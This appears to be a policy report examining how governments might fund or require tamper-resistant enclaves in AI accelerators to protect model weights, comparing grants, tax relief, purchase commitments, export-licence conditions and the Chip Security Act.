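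A multi-year centre can take on larger problems and keep a team together. Indiana University's *SPICE Professor Wang receives NSF Frontiers Award* (2022) announced $9 million for the Center for Distributed Confidential Computing, which several universities run jointly. Indiana's share was $2.9 million. The centre does research and trains people. Its goal is practical enclave-based protection for cloud and edge systems, according to Penn State's *Center for Distributed Confidential Computing*.

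Industry grants are much smaller. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *$91,000 in Grants* (2026) announced a round of university research grants worth about 1 per cent of the NSF centre's award.

Most of the NSF projects above concern CPU enclaves or the software that runs in them, but they can still build expertise that carries over to accelerators. Two of the researchers who later examined Nvidia's H100 came from Ohio State, which received the SGX grant in 2018, and both also appear on the publication list of the Center for Distributed Confidential Computing. But building expertise this way is slow and depends on what individual researchers choose to study, so a call for proposals that named accelerator enclaves would be more direct.

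Broader programmes such as AI Forge in the United States and the British schemes run by DSIT, AISI, ARIA and UKRI have not set money aside for accelerator enclaves.

Besides project grants, funders can pay for doctoral places, which increase the supply of hardware security engineers, though a student who starts now will take years to qualify. Funders can also pay for chip design software and for places on shared production runs, in which several teams split the cost of making prototype chips. These runs suit small parts such as sensors and cryptographic modules, but a university could not realistically make a competitive GPU this way.

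Agreements with vendors could cost the least. A funder could ask Nvidia or AMD to give approved researchers documentation and machines with the enclave switched on, and to promise not to sue anyone who reports a flaw privately before publishing it. The agreement would need to set a date after which researchers may publish. Otherwise the vendor could delay publication indefinitely, and buyers would lose the benefit of independent testing.

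### OpenTitan: from university spin-out to shipped chip

OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust, a small security chip that checks the first code a machine runs and protects the keys that other security features rely on. Remote attestation needs a component of this kind, though OpenTitan isn't an enclave and can't hide a model's weights.

Google, the storage company Western Digital, ETH Zürich, the non-profit lowRISC and other partners publicly launched OpenTitan, an open-source hardware root of trust, in November 2019, according to *OpenTitan, the Open Source Hardware Root-of-Trust, is Shipping Now in Commercial Chromebooks*. LowRISC began as a spin-out from the University of Cambridge's computer science department. In February 2024, it and the coalition announced the project's first commercial-quality chip. The Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton began volume fabrication a year later, according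 to OpenTitan's timeline. In March 2026, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* announced that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale, after seven years of work. LowRISC expected Google to install the chips in its data centres later that year, according to its *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks*.

Universities supplied OpenTitan with people and a founding partner, but companies supplied much of the money. Gardner (2024), writing for the Cambridge department, credits five years of collaboration and investment by coalition members, including Google, Nuvoton and Western Digital. OpenTitan is therefore weak evidence that a research grant can lead to a chip. A large company wanted the product from the start, and it still took seven years to produce a component far simpler than a GPU.

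An evaluation of an open-source silicon root of trust supports the case for outside testing. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC attacked engineering samples and production chips, working with the design teams at Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton. The institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* says that this led to several hardening measures and better tools for future tape-outs. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, had to study Nvidia's enclave through patents and intercepted messages.

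### Do papers become products?

Research papers rarely change a commercial chip unless its vendor cooperates, as early work on GPU enclaves shows. Graviton, a 2018 research design, proposed changing the part of a GPU that processes commands. Its designers could not modify Nvidia's hardware, so they tested the idea in emulation. HIX, a 2019 design, changed the connection between CPU and GPU but didn't protect that connection or the GPU's memory from physical attack. Other teams tried to avoid hardware changes. The first GPU enclave reached the market in 2023, when Nvidia built its own.

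The Graviton paper may have influenced Nvidia, which reportedly began its research about a year later, though at a customer's request. Researchers have had more freedom with other accelerators, including IPUs from the British company Graphcore, whose hardware Gu and colleagues describe as generally easier to customise. Those chips have far fewer users than Nvidia's, so better enclaves on them would protect few frontier models.

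The objection is much weaker against testing. A team that finds a flaw doesn't need the vendor to adopt its ideas, because its report gives the vendor something to fix and shows buyers what to ask for. Grants can also help make research software ready for use without a new chip. Gramine, a program for running applications inside enclaves such as Intel's, began as a research prototype. In 2023 NSF funded researchers to make it dependable enough for wider use, according to Elsevier Pure's *Toward Complete, User-Friendly, and Trustworthy Confidential Computing with Gramine*.

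A funder could support research on attacks, proofs and enclosures without waiting for a vendor, as long as the researchers can get the hardware. For new accelerator designs, it would be sensible to require a vendor or a large buyer as a partner before paying for more than an early prototype.

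## The case for tax relief, prizes and purchase commitments

Nvidia's engineers know where a GPU enclave is weak, which fixes would slow the chip, and which could still go into the next design before tape-out. Officials know little of this, yet they must choose the projects when they award contracts and grants. The argument for commercial incentives is that government should instead lower the cost of security work or guarantee a reward for it, and let vendors decide how to do it.

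Officials can offer a tax credit without judging enclaves, but such a credit does nothing to favour them. A prize or a guaranteed purchase can favour enclaves, but officials must then specify what a good enclave is and how to test it, which requires much of the knowledge they were assumed to lack.

### Research credits and expensing

| Relief | What it gives | Does it cover enclave engineering? |
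|---|---|---|
| US research credit | 14 per cent of research spending above half the recent average, under the simplified method | Yes, for work done in the US |
| US research expensing | Full deduction in the year of spending | Yes, for work done in the US |
| US semiconductor investment credit | 35 per cent of investment in factories | No |
| UK R&D expenditure credit | 20 per cent, itself taxable, so usually worth 15 per cent | Yes |
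| UK enhanced support for small, loss-making, research-intensive companies | Up to about 27 per cent | Yes |

The US research credit covers experimental work that resolves a technical uncertainty and improves a product's function, performance, reliability or quality. Chip design fits that description, and so does most enclave engineering, such as building a memory encryption engine or finding out whether a circuit leaks keys through its power use. The law excludes routine quality testing and research done after commercial production begins, so a vendor could claim for testing a prototype's security by attacking it, but probably not for certifying the finished chip. It also excludes research that someone else funds, so a company can't claim for the part of a project that DARPA pays for.

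A vendor gains less than the headline rate suggests. Under the simplified method, an extra $100 of research spending earns a $14 credit this year, but it reduces later credits by about $7 because it raises the average that the tax authority uses for the next three years.

Expensing lets companies deduct research spending all at once, which brings the tax saving forward but doesn't increase it. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. The tax law of July 2025 let them deduct it immediately again, though the deduction for research abroad is still spread over 15 years. At the US corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, a $200 million domestic project saves $42 million in tax under either rule. Nvidia isn't short of cash, so it has less need to receive that saving early than a company that is.

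Britain similarly requires a project to seek an advance in science or technology by resolving an uncertainty that a competent professional couldn't easily settle. Both chip design and security engineering can qualify. Since April 2024 most companies have claimed relief under a single scheme. Loss-making small companies that devote at least 30 per cent of their spending to research get more generous support, and many chip start-ups fit that description before their first sale.

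None of these reliefs steers work towards enclaves, because they apply the same rate to a faster memory link as to a safer one. Suppose a vendor expects $3 back for every dollar it spends on speed and $1.10 for every dollar it spends on tamper protection. A 20 per cent credit lowers the cost of both projects, so the returns rise to $3.75 and about $1.38, and speed is still the better investment. If the company is short of experienced chip designers rather than money, it will put them on speed and leave tamper protection for later. Even where a credit raises a company's total research spending, the company will spend the extra money on whichever project it already ranked next.

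A government could set a higher rate of tax relief for enclave work alone, but vendors would then have a reason to relabel other work as enclave work. The same engineers design a memory controller for speed and for isolation, and a tax inspector can't easily tell how many hours they spent on each. Officials could require a certificate from NIST or the NCSC before paying the higher rate, but they would still need to define a good enclave.

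### The semiconductor credit pays for factories

The largest American tax incentive for chips, created by the CHIPS Act of 2022, is a credit for investment in plants that make semiconductors or the equipment for producing them. It doesn't reach the companies that design enclaves, such as Nvidia and AMD, because they own no such plants and pay others, mainly Taiwan's TSMC, to make their chips. TSMC can claim the credit for a factory in Arizona, but the amount doesn't depend on whether the chips have enclaves.

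The 2025 tax law raised the credit's rate from 25 to 35 per cent for plants that enter service after 2025, but it still required construction to begin by the end of 2026. Two bills then before Congress would have extended that deadline. The BASIC Act would have added several years, and the STAR Act would also have created a credit for chip design, which the 2025 law did not include. A design credit would at least reach the right companies, but unless Congress tied it to security, it would direct no more money to security than the research credit does.

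### Prizes and milestone payments

A prize pays a fixed sum for a result, and the sponsor doesn't need to know in advance who can achieve it. In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could cross a desert course fastest. No vehicle finished, so DARPA kept the money and doubled the prize for a second race in 2005. Five vehicles finished that race, and a team from Stanford University won. But the teams had to pay for their vehicles themselves, and few start-ups could finance a chip that way.

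Milestone payments divide the reward into stages, so the government and the vendor share the risk. NASA used them from 2006 to get private companies to develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. When one company, Rocketplane Kistler, failed to raise the private money it had promised, NASA ended the agreement after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million and gave the rest of the work to a competitor. For an enclave, a government could pay after a design review, when a test chip works, and when an independent laboratory fails to extract a key, with the largest payment when the chip goes on sale. If that last payment is too small, a vendor may collect the earlier ones and never ship the chip.

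Britain has begun to use both methods for AI, though not for enclaves. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), the autumn Budget put £15 million into an AI Challenge Prize that will begin with health care. The Budget also added £80 million to a scheme that buys research and development from British AI companies. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) explains that winners keep their intellectual property and can get some of the money upfront, because small companies often lack the cash to wait. Upfront payment makes the scheme partly a push incentive, even though the government is a customer. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* reports that the first two contracts went to Arondite, for running AI across military systems, and Doubleword, for making the state's computing cheaper. The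 scheme's subjects include cyber resilience and computing infrastructure, so a proposal for attestation software might fit.

### How an advance market commitment works

An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a specification. In the best-studied example, the governments of Italy, the UK, Canada, Russia and Norway, together with the Gates Foundation, committed $1.5 billion in 2009 to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. They had to settle a specification, a test, a price, a quantity and what would happen if no one qualified. A government making such a commitment for better enclaves would have to settle the same terms.

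The vaccine's sponsors published a target profile that specified requirements such as the strains a vaccine had to cover. A profile for enclaves could require that the chip encrypt its memory, that keys never leave the enclave, and that a customer can verify a whole 72-GPU rack, including its switches. If these requirements are too weak, the government pays a premium for what Nvidia already sells. Overly detailed requirements may lock vendors into one design when a better one exists.

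Enclaves are harder to test than vaccines. A clinical trial measures how well a vaccine works, but an enclave passes if skilled attackers fail to break it within a certain time and budget, and someone may still break it a month later. The attackers would have to work for a laboratory that neither the vendor nor its competitors control. A government could also hold back part of the payment for, say, two years, and cancel that part if researchers found a serious flaw that the vendor couldn't fix.

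The vaccine commitment paid manufacturers $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of the doses they had agreed to supply, which helped repay their investment in factories, and no more than $3.50 a dose after that. The sponsors wanted 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the $1.5 billion matched its share of that target. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year at first, so each could earn 15 per cent of the fund. Chip vendors would need a sharing rule too, because a company that expects to split a fixed reward with a rival will invest less to win it.

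If no vendor qualifies, the government pays nothing but has lost years waiting. Vendors, in turn, risk a later government breaking the promise. In the vaccine scheme, the World Bank guaranteed the donors' pledges, so manufacturers didn't have to trust six sponsors to pay over a decade. American chip companies have particular reason to want a similar guarantee after the government cancelled Natcast's award.

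### What the vaccine commitment achieved

In a 2020 review, the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder credited the programme with immunising more than 150 million children and saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer helped develop the idea of such commitments, so he wasn't a neutral judge. The review's best evidence on speed is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no advance commitment. In the supported countries, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage did.

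People disagree about how much of this the commitment caused. The two vaccines differ in more than their funding, and the Gavi alliance, which ran the programme, was also helping countries pay for and deliver both. GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished their vaccines when the donors signed, and wealthy countries would have bought them anyway. Donald Light, a sociologist who studies drug policy, argued that much of the money would therefore go to extra profit. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières campaigned for years for a lower price. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified only at the end of 2019 and then offered its vaccine for about $2 a dose.

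The critics are probably right that the commitment did little to create the first two vaccines. It more plausibly led companies to build capacity for poor countries sooner than they otherwise would have. This makes purchase commitments more promising for enclave features that engineers know how to build but vendors have put off, such as memory encryption or common attestation evidence. It is weaker evidence that a purchase commitment could produce the side-channel defences that RAND's SL5 requires, because nobody yet knows what the finished product would look like. But the closer a feature is to completion, the more likely the vendor would have shipped it without a commitment.

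### An illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical example, a vendor must spend $200 million on engineering to add a tamper-resistant enclave to its next accelerator. A 20 per cent tax credit returns $40 million of that, whether or not the feature ships. If the government instead promises to pay a premium of $4,000 per chip on 50,000 chips, the vendor can recover the full $200 million, but only if the chips pass the test.

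The credit changes the vendor's decision only if the vendor expects the feature to bring in between $160 million and $200 million from customers. If it expects less, it would still lose money with the credit, and if it expects more, it would have built the feature without the $40 million. The premium can persuade a vendor that expects nothing from customers, but a vendor that had already decided to build the feature would receive $200 million from the premium instead of $40 million from the credit.

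A premium of $4,000 is enough only if the protected chip costs no more to make and is certain to pass the test. A tamper-sensing enclosure adds cost to every unit, and a vendor that fails the test has spent the engineering money for nothing. To break even on average, the vendor needs a premium equal to the extra production cost per chip plus the engineering cost divided by expected sales. Expected sales are 50,000 multiplied by the chance of passing.

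| Extra production cost per chip | Certain to pass | 80% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| $500 | $4,500 | $5,500 | $8,500 |
| $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 |

Suppose a security feature costs $200 million to develop and nothing extra to produce, and the company developing it has an even chance of being paid. The government must then promise $400 million to get the feature. It pays only half the time, so its average cost is still $200 million, but a finance ministry may have to set aside the full $400 million.

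Delay also raises the price. If the vendor receives the money four years after spending its own, and wants a 10 per cent annual return, the $4,000 premium has to rise to about $5,900. A start-up might need far more, or might be unable to borrow against the promise.

Early testing lowers the premium a vendor needs. Suppose half of all designs fail, but a public testbed exposes every failure after $50 million of work, before the vendor spends the other $150 million. The average engineering cost per design then falls from $200 million to $125 million, and the premium the vendor needs falls from $8,000 to $5,000. Combining a testbed with a purchase commitment is therefore worth more than the sum of using each alone.

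Governments can also combine the credit with the premium. With even odds of success and a 20 per cent credit, the vendor needs a premium of only $6,400 per chip. The average public cost remains $200 million, but taxpayers lose $40 million if the design fails. That might be worthwhile if the vendor is a start-up that can't carry the whole risk, but Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development in its 2025 financial year and could easily absorb a $200 million failure.

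### Britain's £150 million commitment

The UK is trying an advance market commitment on AI chips. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2025), set out the first terms in a letter to the House of Lords, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*. The government would act as a "first customer" for British start-ups, spending up to £100 million, subject to due diligence, on AI chips for public supercomputers once the companies reached a performance benchmark.

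In June 2026, the UK government raised its purchase commitment to £150 million and narrowed it to novel chips for inference. The money is part of a £750 million supercomputer for researchers, which will combine chips from established vendors with newer designs. The government then plans a second purchase of specialised chips, worth £250 million. The UK Government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* presents the commitment as support for start-ups and British firms, but foreign companies may be able to win the money. Raconteur's *UK AI funding* points out that ministers want British chips in the machine but have not guaranteed to buy any.

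The government planned to make the award in the summer of 2026. On 29 July, DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might host the supercomputer, still called the commitment "upcoming", and no winner appears to have been announced since. In November the state invested in Fractile, a British designer of inference chips, as part of a funding round of more than £500 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The state bought shares, and Fractile keeps the money whether or not its chips pass a test.

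The government's announced criteria don't include chip security. Its hardware plan says in general terms that public buyers can set expectations for security as well as performance, but describes this commitment only in terms of novelty and performance. The detailed tender could still add security requirements. DSIT does list security standards for the host site, including ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security, and rules on access control, monitoring and staff training. These standards apply to the organisation that runs the machine and don't cover its chips.

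The public terms also omit much of what a vendor would need for the calculation above, including the price per chip, the minimum quantity, and what happens to the money if no company reaches the benchmark. An award in 2026 would make the scheme look more like an ordinary contract with a performance condition than an open promise to any company that passes.

The first chips are due to start operating in early 2028. A company that won in late 2026 would have little more than a year to deliver, so it would need a design close to tape-out, when adding an enclave would be expensive or impossible. The £250 million purchase is a better opportunity, because those chips aren't due until the 2029/30 financial year and DSIT expects to adapt the system's requirements as technology changes. According to ARIA's *Scaling Compute*, the Scaling Inference Lab builds complete racks of AI hardware, so its engineers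 could test an enclave that spans many chips before the government buys.

The £150 million commitment, roughly $200 million, gives a start-up much more reason to change its design than it gives Nvidia, whose data-centre business took in more than that every day even in its 2025 financial year. But if the government buys chips outright at an assumed $30,000 each, it gets fewer than 7,000, and an enclave costing $200 million would add about $30,000 to the cost of each one. If the government instead paid a $4,000 premium on chips that private data centres buy, the same money would cover 50,000 chips, and the protection would reach companies that hold valuable weights.

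## The case for tying security to market access

Permission to sell its chips matters far more to a company as large as Nvidia than a purchase commitment of £150 million. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold in the China region in the three months to October 2026, even though it had told investors to expect no revenue from China. That is twelve times the $200 million that the vendor in the earlier example had to spend on a tamper-resistant enclave. Nobody proposes to trade better enclaves for sales to China, but the figure shows how much even a heavily restricted market is worth. A government that controls access to such markets can offer a large vendor more than any grant could, at little cost to taxpayers.

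Vendors have changed products before to keep access to a market. After the US restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, Nvidia released the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower links between chips, which kept it under the legal limit. But Nvidia only had to slow an existing feature, which is much easier than adding a tamper-resistant enclave.

Governments can use market access in four ways, and each one puts pressure on a different company first.

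| Lever | Legal authority in the US | Who responds first | What that company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier export licences | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Chip vendor | Foreign customers |
| Faster permits and energy | Environmental, energy and defence production laws | AI developer or data centre builder | An earlier opening date |
| Government purchasing and cloud certification | Procurement law and the FedRAMP programme | Cloud provider | Government customers |
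| Legal mandate | A new act of Congress | Every vendor the act covers | The right to keep selling, with rivals bearing the same cost |

### Easier export licences

The Commerce Department decides which AI chips need an export licence and how strictly to judge each application. CNAS proposes that it use this power to reward security:

1. Commerce publishes a list of hardware security features.
2. A vendor builds them into its chips.
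3. When the vendor applies to sell those chips to a country such as Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates, officials presume that they will approve the sale. For chips without the features, they presume that they will refuse.
4. If the government later tightens its controls, the new restrictions don't apply to chips that have the features.

The Commerce Department has already shown interest in the idea. When it updated its export controls in October 2023, it asked for hardware designs that could limit the training of dangerous models and suggested that it might exempt chips that used them.

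The proposal threatens vendors as much as it rewards them. When CNAS wrote, officials already presumed approval for sales to Vietnam and the Emirates, so vendors that complied would keep that presumption and others would lose it. The threat works only if Commerce is willing to refuse licences, which recent events make easier to believe. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business".

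CNAS would start with location checks and might later add features that disable chips without a valid licence or prevent them from joining large clusters. These features restrict the chip's owner but don't protect model weights. Tamper protection would do both, because an owner who can't open the chip can't disable its controls or read its memory. CNAS expects tamper resistance to be a major factor in deciding which chips to exempt.

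The US came closer to tying exports to the protection of weights in the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), certain foreign data centres that ran export-controlled models would have had to meet extensive security requirements from 2026. One was to make the weights accessible only through a narrow software interface, so that even a rogue employee with physical access couldn't steal them. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025.

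Two months later, Executive Order 14320 set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, models and services abroad. Each proposal must include measures to secure its models. In December 2025, Commerce was still collecting comments on how to evaluate packages. *American AI Exports Program Comments* (Jang, 2025), a submission from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, asked it to consider whether the accelerators in a package have their own enclaves. This would give companies that offer such protection a better chance of winning the government's support. Jang also appears to have written the Substack comparison of vendors' enclaves, so the two sources are probably not independent.

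Jang claims that accelerator enclaves protect weights even when local staff or officials have physical access to the machine. This is too optimistic for current products, because GPU enclaves still lack the physical protection that matters most when a foreign government controls the building. If Commerce gave credit for any enclave at all, it would reward Nvidia for something it already sells and might encourage developers to send weights to places where they aren't safe. Jang also suggests looking at how thoroughly outsiders have tested an enclave through audits, bug bounties and simulated attacks, which would be a much better basis for a licence.

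Her comment also gives an example of how stating a need can achieve little without a deadline. In May 2024, Google DeepMind listed TPUs with confidential computing among the protections for its most capable models. Google makes the TPU, but the chip still had no enclave of its own in early 2026.

### Faster permits and energy

AI developers are often short of electricity, so a site that opens a year early can be worth more to them than a subsidy. IFP proposed in 2025 that the federal government create "special compute zones", where companies could quickly build AI clusters that draw at least five gigawatts.

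The government would first choose places with room for new power supplies, such as federal land, retired coal plants and sites with existing nuclear capacity. Agencies would then speed up permits, using emergency provisions of the National Environmental Policy Act and the national security exemption in the Endangered Species Act. Under the Defense Production Act, officials could prioritize orders of gas turbines and transformers for these sites and offer loans. In return, AI and computing companies would commit to security strong enough to resist attacks by a state.

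Tying permits to security puts pressure on the right company, because a developer that needs a permit would have to buy suitable chips and use their protection. IFP also argues that spending on security would no longer put a company at a competitive disadvantage, since it would get its data centre sooner in return.

A single zone could create a large market. If each accelerator needs about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, five gigawatts would supply 2.5 million of them. An engineering cost of $200 million spread over that many chips is $80 per chip, a tiny part of an accelerator's price. If the government bought protection for only 50,000 chips, the same cost would be $4,000 per chip. Any extra production cost would be added to these figures.

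The bargain has gaps, however. A developer could train a model inside a zone and then copy the weights to less secure data centres to serve customers, so the security commitments would have to cover the weights wherever they are copied. The government also loses much of its leverage once a site is running, unless its loans or permits carry lasting conditions. And it has less to offer if companies can get fast permits anyway, as an executive order of July 2025 already promises large data centre projects quicker federal approval.

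### Government purchasing and cloud certification

A company that wants to sell cloud services to US federal agencies usually needs certification under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). In a report commissioned by Britain's ARIA, Petrie and colleagues suggest adding tamper protection and attestation to security standards such as FedRAMP's. They would also require both features in chips bought for high-security government work, unless this would seriously obstruct the purchase. They want these measures to create demand for a more ambitious device, in which a tamper-proof case holds an AI chip and a second processor that can check how people use the chip.

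Certification affects chip vendors indirectly, through cloud providers. If FedRAMP's managers require accelerator enclaves, an assessor checks whether a cloud provider has them. A provider that wants to keep its government customers has to buy chips with enclaves, and its vendors have to supply them. The Defense Department once used its purchasing similarly to spread the TPM, a simpler security chip.

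Cloud providers can meet a federal security requirement by building separate data centres for government customers and leaving the rest unchanged. That would protect the government's data but might do little to protect a model's weights. If a developer serves the same model to federal agencies and the public, a thief can copy the weights from the less protected data centres. To protect the weights, the requirement would have to cover every place they are stored or used, and a developer might give up federal sales rather than comply.

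Congress has given the Defense Department a clearer instruction. LawAI lists physical and cybersecurity procurement requirements for AI among the notable parts of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year, which became law in December 2025. According to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, the standards cover supply chains, tampering, data theft and risks from staff. An enclave helps protect against tampering and data theft, so the department could use these standards to ask for one.

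A security requirement can conflict with other aims of the same act. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the intelligence agencies must write model contract terms that encourage competition and reduce their dependence on proprietary information. Nvidia appears to be the only vendor whose accelerators have their own enclaves, so an immediate requirement would give it the government's business and exclude AMD, Google and Amazon. A requirement announced several years ahead would give those companies time to catch up, and they would have the strongest reason to act because they have the most to lose from it.

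### A legal mandate and the Chip Security Act

A mandate gives vendors nothing beyond the right to sell, which they already have, though it does make their competitors spend the same money. The closest the US has come to a mandate on AI chips is the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to stop companies from smuggling exported chips into China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips there in 2024 and 2025.

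The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By early December it was close to becoming law. On 3 December, according to Eastland's sources, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add it to the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

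Congressional leaders had not released the final text, though Eastland's sources said the changes were minimal. The most detailed recent version is a June amendment to the House defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). It would set the following timetable for Commerce.

| Deadline after the bill becomes law | What Commerce does |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Reports to Congress on possible security mechanisms and incentives |
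| 270 days | Proposes regulations |
| 1 year | Requires exported AI chips to have a mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted them |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | Assesses stronger mechanisms, including protection against tampering |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | May require the stronger mechanisms |

None of the basic mechanisms has to involve an enclave. Commerce could accept periodic inspections, confirmation from a reliable company that it still has all its chips, or a software check of each chip's location. The amendment doesn't let Commerce require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It also exempts chips in the US, where American developers keep many of their most valuable weights.

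The later assessments are more promising because they cover the right questions about an enclave. Commerce would have to study how to prevent tampering and unauthorised access, how much the protections would slow the chip, whether they would add new weaknesses, and how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat them. But Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, calculates in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill becomes law. For a bill signed in December 2026, that means the end of 2030, and Commerce could also decide to require nothing.

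The bill also contains a possible reward, since Commerce could use its reports to recommend looser export controls for chips with approved mechanisms, much as CNAS proposed. The original version, Office of Representative Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), mentioned larger and faster shipments to partner countries.

The threat of legislation has already had some effect. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require many of the companies that rent out its chips abroad to install its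 Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a chip's location for government audits. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate three days later, so the bill wasn't the only pressure on the company. Nvidia's quick response is good evidence that a large vendor will deploy software it already has, but weaker evidence that it will build enclaves, which need new hardware.

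Nvidia has also fought such laws successfully. In 2025 it led a lobbying campaign that got the Gain AI Act removed from that year's defence bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. Because companies value market access, they will comply with conditions on it, but they will also spend heavily to prevent those conditions from being imposed.

### Tracking a chip is not protecting its weights

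A location check shows the government where a chip is. In the version CNAS describes, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Several servers together can show that a chip isn't in China. But these checks don't hide the model running on the chip. A data centre in Malaysia could pass every location check while one of its technicians copied the weights.

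If smugglers moved the chip to China, its enclave would keep working and would hide the new owner's models from investigators.

Location verification and secure enclaves share some parts. A chip must prove its identity before anyone can trust its reply to a location check, and attestation can provide that proof. Tamper protection helps secure both. But researchers cited by CNAS thought a software-only location check might cost less than $1 million to develop, partly because it could use attestation features that Nvidia's chips already have. Vendors could therefore comply with a tracking law without improving their enclaves.

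A 2026 Senate text published by GovInfo explicitly counts copying a model's weights as unauthorised access to AI. A chip security law could use similar language and require protection against such copying.

### The missing standard

None of these four levers works without a standard, because an official has to decide whether a chip qualifies. A licensing officer can't presume approval for a "secure" chip if nobody has defined the word. A developer can't promise to meet an undefined requirement in return for a permit, an assessor can't certify that a chip meets it, and a court would struggle to enforce it. Petrie and colleagues say a lack of suitable standards, such as one for tamper protection on AI chips, often holds up policies like these.

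Existing standards cover parts of the problem. The US government's FIPS 140-3 sets four levels of security for the hardware and software that handle encryption keys, with requirements on physical attacks and side channels. However, the vendor chooses which parts of a product to submit, so it could certify a small security processor inside a GPU and leave out the memory that holds the weights. Caliptra, an open specification for a root of trust, helps a chip prove what software it has started but doesn't hide a running model. IFP would apply FIPS 140-3, FedRAMP's highest level and the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules for contractors to the most advanced AI data centres, but acknowledges that even together they don't fully protect against the most sophisticated attackers.

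In December 2025, Jang found no international standard for accelerator enclaves. China adopted a national framework for confidential computing in January of that year, but it doesn't cover accelerators.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised technical standards for high-security AI data centres, with NIST and the defence and intelligence agencies in charge. NIST held a workshop in July 2026, but it did not produce a rule that licensing officers can apply. Two other efforts aim at different levels of protection. RAND's standard is for SL3, and the SL5 Task Force's overlay is for SL5, the most demanding level. "Overlay" is NIST's term for a set of security controls adapted to a particular kind of system.

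Whether a standard requires enclaves depends on the security level it sets. RAND's 2024 benchmark doesn't include confidential computing until SL4, so a company could meet an SL3 standard based on it without using an enclave. An SL5 standard would require enclaves, but also defences that nobody can buy yet. A government that wanted to influence the next generation of chips would need a standard between the two, with separate requirements for the accelerator, the links between chips and the physical enclosure. Neither RAND nor the task force can make its work binding, so an agency would have to adopt it.

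### Would rules freeze immature designs?

Enclaves for accelerators have been on sale only since 2023, and engineers still disagree about how to build them. A rule written that year might have required Nvidia's two-enclave arrangement, leaving vendors little reason to develop the stricter design in which only the accelerator can obtain the key. Companies also plan chips years before they sell them, so a rule can be out of date before the first compliant chip appears. The Chip Security Act carries some of this risk because the June text ties its first requirements to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law.

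Supporters of regulation can reply that a rule could specify a test instead of a design. For example, a chip might qualify if an independent team, given the vendor's documentation, physical access and three months, failed to extract a key or any weights. A vendor could pass with encrypted memory, a tamper-sensing case or a method not yet invented. As attackers improved, officials could lengthen the test or give the team better equipment without rewriting the rest of the rule.

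This reply is mostly right, but tests have their own problems. Passing one is useful evidence that a chip resists physical tampering, because the laboratory can report which tools it used and how far it got. It is weaker evidence about side channels, because an attacker may later find a signal that the laboratory never measured. Vendors may also design chips to pass the test rather than to stop real attackers. And if every new chip needs a three-month evaluation before export, a company that releases one each year can export it for only nine months before the next comes out.

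Officials could reduce the delay by testing prototypes before tape-out and granting a provisional licence that they could withdraw if the finished chip failed. They could also try the test on a small government purchase, where a flaw in it would affect only one contract, before applying it to export licences or writing it into law.

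## The case for leaving the work to vendors

Every incentive described so far requires officials to choose a project, a specification or a test, and they may choose badly. The alternative is to let vendors decide what to build and customers decide what to buy. Nvidia built the first GPU enclave that way, and it has far more money and engineers for the next one than any public programme is likely to offer.

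### How Nvidia built the first GPU enclave

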